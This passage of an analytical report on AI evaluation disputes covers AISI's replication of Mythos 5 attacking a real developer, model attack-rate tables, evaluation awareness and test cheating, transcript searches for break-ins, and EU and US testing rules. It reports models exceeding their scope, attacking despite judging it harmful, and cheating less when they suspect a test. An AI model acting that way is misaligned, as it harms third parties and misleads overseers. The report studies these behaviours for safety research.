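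In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. No operator was there, and the software always sent a stock reply telling the model to use its best judgement. The model treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs. A defender of the model could say that a human would have refused. A critic could answer that people often leave agents to work alone, so the missing operator is realistic. Evaluators could test how much the stock reply affects the results in a separate comparison, by replacing it with a refusal in half the runs.

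### AISI's replications

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis of the July incident. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) started from the record of the most serious run, stopped just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The researchers edited the summary that the model relied on to remember its earlier work, adding evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They tested nine levels of editing, from 0 to 16 edits, and ran each level 25 times per model, letting the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

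After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. Yet when it continued the task, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

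These results weaken the defence that Mythos 5 attacked a real person because it had reasonably concluded that everyone it met was part of the exercise. If that were the explanation, telling it otherwise should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it often had poor reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. For example, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

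Every run began after the model had committed to the attack, so the experiment shows only how hard the model was to stop, not how often it would start an attack. Similarly, in XenoSpectrum's account of the two October analyses, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. The table shows these rates and the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning when it did not try.

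| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
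| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work, so GPT-5.5's rate might rise if an attack became easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle and had no chance to continue.

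These percentages don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. AISI generated the scenarios with guidance on which situations were likely to provoke the behaviour, and each began with a record of failed attempts. That may be why Mythos 5's rate was 60% here and 21% in July. Another set of simulations suggests that the ranking of models is more informative than the rates. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an earlier Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. AISI and Anthropic both found a large improvement, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. They used different scenarios and definitions of a harmful act, so neither figure can be called the model's rate of misbehaviour.

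### Why did newer models behave better?

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models did far better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs.

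Evaluation awareness could distort these results in either direction. A model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may hold back, while one that thinks its targets are fake may attack them more readily. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results. AISI's scenarios may therefore have overstated the problem in GPT-6 Astra and understated it in Opus 5.5.

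Suspicion of being tested could explain all of Mythos 5.1's improvement only if the model suspected a test in 99.5% of runs. This assumes that it attacked 60% of the time, like Mythos 5, when it did not suspect a test, and never attacked when it did, for an overall rate of 0.3%. Such frequent suspicion is possible, because models do not always write down their suspicions, but it is a demanding condition. A mixed explanation is easier to believe. If training had cut the attack rate among unsuspecting runs from 60% to 3%, and the model suspected a test 90% of the time, the overall rate would also be 0.3%. The improvement would then be real, but the model would attack ten times as often in comparable real situations as it did in the test.

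A small experiment on a different kind of misbehaviour found signs of both effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and began some runs with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
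| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time and the older model 57%, a difference that better training could explain. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's rate by 27 points and the older model's by only 4. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line, so awareness might also explain some of the original difference between the models. The comparison used one artificial task, and Peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

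AISI could run a similar comparison with Mythos 5.1 by removing as many signs of a test as possible from half the runs. If the rate in those runs stayed near zero, that would support Anthropic's explanation, while a sharp rise would suggest that awareness of being tested had kept the rate low. Each half would need several hundred runs because the current rate is only one run in 300.

Changes to AISI's own tests could create the same kind of confusion. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. If next year's models cause fewer incidents,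 the new controls may be the reason. Running Mythos 5 again under those controls would provide a baseline for comparison.

### A dispute over voting information

Comparison runs are much easier when nobody can get hurt. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date, including one in three from Anthropic's Claude and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model, so some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website.

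The objection has the same form as the one about AISI's filters, although this was not a dangerous-capability evaluation, and anyone can check it. The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of answer, but its strength depends on how many questions the testers asked on the website. If the true error rate were 33% through the developer interface and 20% on the website, they would need about 170 questions on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 questions on each, the results could easily look comparable. The testers would need fewer questions if they put the same ones to both on the same day and compared the answers in pairs.

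Anthropic's objection also applies only to people who use the website. The Las Vegas Sun reported on a similar test from 2024, in which five models answered voters' questions and about 50 experts rated half the answers inaccurate. The experts had also used developer interfaces. They acknowledged that these do not always give the same answers as the websites, but pointed out that other AI services rely on them. A voter who uses a news company's app built on Claude may get that company's safeguards and possibly none of Anthropic's. For that voter, the developer interface may be the more realistic test.

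### Evidence from ordinary traffic

Claims about tendency can also be checked against records of what models have already done. iTnews reports that AISI searched around 40,000 past evaluation transcripts for behaviour like that seen in July. Anthropic also searched its transcripts after separate incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems because a testing partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

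One break-in per 120 million sessions is not a valid estimate of how often Claude breaks into real systems, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity. An automated scan picked out only 9.2 million of them for closer review. Dividing by that smaller number would also give a poor estimate, because a transcript can mention a web address that the model could not reach. The transcripts also came largely from testing and training, so they provide little evidence about customer use.

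OpenAI's report on GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, describes a simulation of deployment that used its staff's sessions with Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how a new model will misbehave. In this kind of test, a developer takes real past sessions, gives the new model everything up to a certain point, lets it continue with simulated tools, and counts the harmful or dishonest acts. The tasks then have roughly the same mix as in real use and contain fewer of the clues that give away an invented scenario.

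According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI also reported a "simulation awareness" rate of 0.76% in its internal deployment traffic, counting cases in which a model doing real work reasoned that it was in a simulation. If that rate is per session, a million sessions would include 7,600 such cases. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model said the test was fake. A model can make the same mistake when the people involved are real, as Mythos 5 did in July.

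Replayed traffic works well for testing whether a coding agent will attack strangers during routine work, but poorly for questions about misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 comes from a serious attacker, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including such a conversation. Sessions from a company's own staff may include none. The records also come from people who used an older model, and a more capable model may attract attackers who had no use for the older one.

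A recorded attacker also cannot adapt. If the new model refuses a request that the old one answered, a real criminal would rephrase it or try another account, but the next message in the record is a reply to the old model. Developers can fix this by having skilled testers take over the session at that point and keep pursuing a harmful goal. The result would measure how often determined people succeed. To estimate how often such attacks would succeed in deployment, developers would still need to know how many of their users are like those testers, which they cannot reliably learn from the recorded traffic.

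## What do existing laws, standards and access agreements settle?

Many disputes over evaluations would be shorter if a law or contract specified beforehand which model variant, scaffold and test conditions count as evidence. The European Union has the most detailed rules on this. American laws and agreements mostly leave the choice to developers or keep the details secret. Evaluators' own contracts deal more with access and publication than with test design.

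### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", including large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the Act's requirements. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

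The part of the Code that covers evaluations, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign to use state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario and "match the expected use context", for example by using equivalent scaffolds or tools. If a developer plans to sell a coding agent with internet access, a test without internet access fails the second requirement, even if the evaluators are better at prompting than any misuse actor.

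The Code also says that evaluators should have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Developers must also test their safeguards under attack. They then send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. This is close to the double reporting that Bowen and colleagues recommended.

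But the developer writes the risk scenarios, and the Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". If a developer's cyber scenarios include only amateurs, it has to match only what amateurs could do. The Code separately requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because the Code sets no token budget, number of attempts or amount of engineering time. It also requires evaluations to have external validity, but has no rule on whether a cyber range needs defenders.

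The Code is stronger on what happens after a test. A developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. It must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially changes what the model can do, or if developments "materially undermine the external validity" of its evaluations. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before selling the changed version. A developer that tested a model with 2 million tokens per attempt would therefore have trouble relying on that result after offering customers 50 million per attempt.

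The Code also guards against the gradual drift that can occur when developers compare each model only with its predecessor. A developer may skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the reference model must have had a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. Successive small gains would therefore add up if the reference model stayed the same. Developers may still disregard minor capability increases that cause no material increase in risk, and they judge this themselves.

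The AI Office receives the full report, including at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but the public may get only a summary. A dispute in the press can therefore continue for months even though the AI Office has the facts that would settle it.

### The AI Office's power to run its own test

Article 92 of the AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the Code. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either because the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is a developer interface.)

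Before requesting access, the office "may initiate a structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This would be a good time to agree on the variant, scaffold and conditions of the official test, but the dialogue is optional, and Article 92 does not require it to cover any of those subjects. The article also does not specify whether access to a "model" includes a helpful-only version, although the office could argue that "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include one.

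Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can force a developer to give it access to a model, which no American agency can do under the arrangements described below. It must still decide what a representative test would be.

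### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied to large developers since January 2026. It defines the harm of concern as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how to test for that risk. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses such risks. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

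The law requires a developer to comply with the framework it has published. If a developer commits in its framework to testing a helpful-only version with a budget of 50 million tokens, but tests only the public product with 2 million, it has broken the law and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it commits only to "appropriate testing", there is much less to enforce. The developer also explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and it can change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

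New York's RAISE Act is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. Those records would have helped with comparison runs, which are impossible without a record of the original settings. Amendments agreed with the governor then replaced much of the bill with language close to California's.

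### Federal testing in the United States

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the agreements as focused on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Public descriptions of the agreements include few details about the test conditions. In practice, CAISI and the developer can decide many of these conditions between themselves, as they did for GPT-5.5, when OpenAI supplied two versions of the model. Another developer could supply just one version without breaking any public rule.

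President Trump added a second voluntary scheme on June 2, 2026, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing.

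The American framework provides for at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, while the EU Code gives a minimum of 20 business days as its example for most evaluations. The American period also ends before the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public launch. The government could therefore be testing a version two release stages earlier than the one the public will use.

The framework's details might address this, but officials have kept them secret. The framework met its August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

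Secrecy has some justification, because developers could train their models on public tasks, and the scores would then overstate the models' skill at unfamiliar ones. A Tech Policy Press commentary suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a screen based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether their models face review. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of scaffold and the budgets they use without revealing any tasks. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge whether a "covered" model is dangerous in ordinary use or only with a government's resources.

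The framework also omits open-weight models, for which permissive tests are often the most realistic because any user can remove the safeguards. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* cites a Reuters report that officials told companies the testing would not include these models.

At the White House in late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and describes its requirements for outside assessments as broad.

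### Voluntary guidance

Guidance can be more specific than law because it is voluntary. In a January 2026 draft, NIST, the US standards agency, advises people who run automated benchmarks to define their objective first, design a protocol to suit it, and report enough detail for others to interpret the result. Following this advice would expose many differences between a test and a deployment, but it wouldn't determine which deployment the test should represent.

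RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the same three qualities that the EU Code requires. The suggestions cover human uplift studies and benchmarks, from design to documentation. A company could use them to support a claim that it had complied with the Code, but RAND calls them preliminary, and companies are not required to follow them.

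The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly ties access to the claim under test, but the standard binds only those who agree to use it. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, points to early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

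### Three levels of access

Evaluators may know which set-up they want to test but lack the access to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It also defines three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level above it in the table.

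| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending requests and reading answers, including from checkpoints and a helpful-only version; reading the model's reasoning; switching filters off | The system prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, safeguards, and brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model chooses its words, the probability of each token, and the filters' responses | Settings used when the model runs, and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
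| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal activity and to the filters, and fine-tuning towards any goal | Full internal test reports, details of the training data, and the design of the scaffold | More than 20 business days |

The additional access at AL2 can make a large difference to tests for rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a request with a particular harmful command. Evaluators who can only read answers need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the command once. If they can see the probability of each token, and the command consists of three tokens with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, they can multiply:

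0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001.

This gives the chance of that exact wording. The total chance of a harmful answer could be higher, because the model might express the same thing in many other ways.

Limited access often causes later disputes because it leaves several explanations for an evaluation's results open. If a model fails and the evaluators cannot read its reasoning, they may not know whether it lacked the skill, refused or held back. If they cannot fine-tune it, critics can reasonably suspect that an attacker with the weights would get better results from it. If the developer has not described the deployed tools and settings, the evaluators cannot say how closely their test resembles the product.

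A short testing period makes these problems worse. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time usually have to rely on existing tests and cannot repeat the ones that fail for technical reasons. But a longer period gives the developer more time to change the model before release, so evaluators may need to repeat some tests on the launch version. SecureBio planned to do this for GPT-5.5.

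Charnock and colleagues unofficially interpret AL1 as the minimum under the EU Code, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more experimental. The Code requires "adequate" access and often adds "as appropriate", and they acknowledge that people can disagree about which level is appropriate in a given case. The Code also requires tests to match the expected use context, which could be difficult below AL3 because outside evaluators would not learn the design of the developer's scaffold. They might know which tools the product has and still build a much worse scaffold around them.

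More access would settle many disputes about variants and elicitation, but it would help much less with disputes about the environment. Evaluators could have full access to the internals of the model from the office example and still disagree with its developer about whether a realistic office has someone watching the network.

### Who can edit, redact or publish the findings

Readers need to know a test's conditions to judge whether it was representative, so it matters who controls the published text. METR has worked with developers under several arrangements.

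In a 2025 review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time, so the checklist helped METR more than its readers, who had to trust that the answers supported the conclusion.

METR later assessed internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over METR's conclusions.

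METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6 and automated research, with an appendix explaining the differences. This is a good way to handle a disagreement because readers can see what changed after Anthropic responded. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including an internal survey and private tests. METR tried to mark where such evidence had informed its own conclusions.

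Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) reports further terms in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

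In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR described Anthropic's redaction rights as covering "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have been subject to different terms. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who doubt METR's interpretation have little evidence for testing another.

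Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster, which is a legitimate reason for some secrecy. The AI Evaluator Forum would accept redactions for purposes such as protecting intellectual property and public safety, but only through a time-limited process. Under the EU Code, when independent evaluators study a model after release, the developer's disclosure procedure cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

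How independent an evaluator must be is also unsettled. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. The forum's letter would also exclude organisations that do other significant business with frontier developers. On the day the forum published it, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. The two firms had partnered in 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, so the forum's criteria would probably exclude Accenture. Its findings could still be right, but if it chose mild test conditions and reported a low risk, critics would have an obvious reason to question the choice. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

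In August 2026, after AISI's cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI addressed the conditions of testing more directly. It promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also planned to set expectations about monitoring and when to stop a test, and to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers. These are the right subjects, but OpenAI did not promise to publish the outcome or adopt any particular rule, so outside evaluators gain no right to a given set-up. OpenAI's separate playbook for third-party evaluations recommends different set-ups for different claims, but only as advice.

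### Disagreements that no instrument resolves

Suppose the developer in the office example has signed the EU Code. It has amateurs try to misuse its public product against a defended network and finds that 2% of attempts succeed. The institute gives two skilled programmers a version without filters and an undefended network, and finds that 60% of their attempts succeed. Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office any available report from outside evaluators who took part in its assessment, but doesn't have to endorse it. The AI Office would then have both results, but the Code has no rule for deciding which to give more weight.

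The developer first decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and other uncertainties, but it also proposes the size of that margin. The AI Office can challenge the decision and run its own test under Article 92. Its staff would have to choose an attacker, a budget and a network for that test, and the developer could call those choices unrepresentative too.

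In California, the outcome would depend largely on the developer's published framework. If it named amateurs as the relevant attackers, the institute's result alone would not show a violation. Under the federal schemes, the developer could release the model despite the government's objections.

A comparison run could show how much of the gap came from the missing filters and how much from the missing defenders. None of these instruments specifically obliges the two sides to do one, determines who pays, or requires the developer to keep the tested variant available until the dispute ends. They also don't settle what to conclude when a test designed to measure a capability reveals a tendency, as AISI's test did in July. The Code's list of conditions that would undermine a developer's case for safety comes closest to an advance commitment, but the developer writes the list alone, and evaluators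 who might later disagree don't have to approve it.

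## What can evaluators and developers agree on before a test?

The law leaves many of these choices open, but an evaluator and a developer can settle them by writing an evaluation protocol before anyone sees results. In it, they set out what they will test, how they will test it and what they will take each result to show. Agreeing is easier at this stage because neither side knows yet which conditions it will want to dispute. Drug regulators, statisticians, journal editors and psychologists with opposing views have all tried some form of advance agreement, with mixed results.

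### Agreeing a drug trial with the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. A company can spend years on a trial and then learn that FDA officials no longer accept its design. *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* (Valentine and Varond, 2016) explains that Congress introduced the Special Protocol Assessment because companies complained about such late changes.

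The company sends FDA its protocol before the trial starts, and FDA aims to answer within 45 days. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), an agreement covers the features that determine whether the trial could support approval, such as who may take part, the dose, the main outcome and the planned analysis. It does not cover minor details or guarantee approval. If they cannot agree, FDA tells the company by letter, and the company can still run the trial.

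After the trial begins, FDA and the company can change the agreement if both agree in writing. FDA can withdraw on its own only if it identifies a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. It must then explain its reasons and offer a meeting, and the company can appeal. FDA is also no longer bound if the company departs from the protocol, for example by changing the main outcome. Between 1997 and 2016, FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements and rescinded fewer than 1% of them.

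One of the exceptions followed a successful trial. In 2009, FDA agreed that Amarin could test its drug Vascepa by measuring triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and the drug lowered them as planned. By 2013, however, other studies had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks and similar events, and FDA rescinded the agreement. Amarin asked the responsible FDA division to reconsider. According to BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA*, the division refused to reinstate the agreement but accepted that Amarin had good grounds for a separate trial that counted cardiovascular events directly. BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update* reports that officials at two successive levels of FDA then rejected Amarin's appeals. Valentine and Varond complain that FDA's published reasons for rescinding give it "nearly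 unlimited discretion".

Evaluators and developers can limit later arguments by agreeing in advance on what evidence would make them both stop accepting a simulated network as a substitute for a company's real one, such as a finding that models that succeed on the simulation usually fail on real networks. Amarin's trial relied on a similar substitution. It measured triglycerides correctly, but the FDA no longer accepted them as a substitute for heart attacks.

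### Saying exactly what the test estimates

Two sides can approve the same protocol and still expect different numbers from it. Bretz (2025), in slides on trial statistics, gives the example of the drug dapagliflozin. The discussion between its maker and the FDA was imprecise, and people failed to recognise that some of the "missing data" were not missing.

Regulators and drug companies developed the estimand framework in response to problems like this. They completed it in 2019, and the US regulator, the FDA, issued it as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). An estimand is a precise description of the effect a trial sets out to measure. It specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome for each patient and the statistic that summarises those outcomes. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the drug, adding another one or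 dying. These events occur after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists.

Refusals are intercurrent events in an AI test. Suppose the institute makes 100 attempts on its office network. The model never refuses in 80 of them, and it gets the file in 40 of those. In the other 20, it refuses partway, the tester rephrases the request, and the model gets the file 5 times. The institute then repeats those 20 attempts with a version trained not to refuse, which gets the file 12 times. The framework's five strategies for handling intercurrent events give different results.

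| Strategy | Question it addresses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How often does the attacker get the file, whether or not the model refuses along the way? | 45% |
| Composite | How often does the attacker get the file without meeting a refusal? | 40% |
| Hypothetical | How often would the attacker get the file if the model never refused? | 52% |
| Principal stratum | How often does the attacker succeed in attempts that would not provoke a refusal? | 50% |
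| While on treatment | How far does the model get before it refuses or finishes? | A number of steps, not a success rate |

A developer who reports 40% and a critic who reports 52% may agree about everything that happened. The right figure for a claim about persistent users of the public product is 45%, while 52% is closer to the figure for someone with stolen weights.

The 50% figure can mislead evaluators when they compare models. The FDA warns against comparing only the patients who avoided an event, because the patients who avoid it may differ between treatments. Likewise, evaluators who compare two models only on the attempts each did not refuse may be comparing them on different tasks.

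Regulators have adopted the framework widely, which suggests that they find it useful, but adoption alone is not evidence that disputes have become rarer.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

Researchers can also write a good plan and then not follow it. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 psychology studies whose plans the researchers had preregistered, or recorded in advance. All but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that 28% of papers, only four in total, either kept to the plan or disclosed all changes. Some departures improve a study, but readers can judge them only if researchers disclose them.

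A registered report is harder to ignore because an editor oversees it. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer this format. Researchers can later make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but they may add exploratory analyses.

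*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap. But psychologists' predictions are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so selective publication or flexible analysis probably explains much of the gap. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than similar ordinary papers and equally novel, though the sample included only 29 registered reports.

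Selective publication would distort AI evaluations too. A developer might withhold an alarming result, or an evaluator might lose interest in a reassuring one. Both sides therefore need to commit to publishing before they know the result.

### Opponents who design a test together

Preregistration holds researchers to their own plan, but their critics may dislike that plan from the start. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together.

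The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about the conjunction effect, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, people who read a description of a woman called Linda may think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Hertwig claimed that the effect disappears when people estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports tests of this claim in experiments that both men had agreed on, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

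Asking for frequencies did not remove the effect by itself. But the effect did disappear when the researchers used clearer wordings that Hertwig had proposed and also removed some filler questions. Mellers and colleagues report that Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed, with no support for ambiguous wording as the explanation.

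A much larger project ended similarly. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two theories on 256 people. Supporters of both theories helped decide in advance what would count as a pass or a fail and what each outcome would mean, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. The researchers had decided beforehand which predictions mattered most, but had no formal rule for combining mixed results and left readers to weigh the evidence.

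Adversarial collaborations rarely convert anyone to the opposing view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 people who had taken part in 13 of these projects. About a third said someone's beliefs had shifted, and nobody said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own. Yet 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again, and most thought the work was better than their other research. People whose projects had collapsed did not reply, so these answers are probably too favourable. Participants recommended a neutral arbiter and detailed written agreements, "almost as a contract" in one participant's words.

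Before a test, evaluators and developers can agree on how to respond to a result without agreeing on what it means. A developer may still believe its model is harmless but delay the launch because the model crossed a threshold the developer had accepted.

### Writing the protocol

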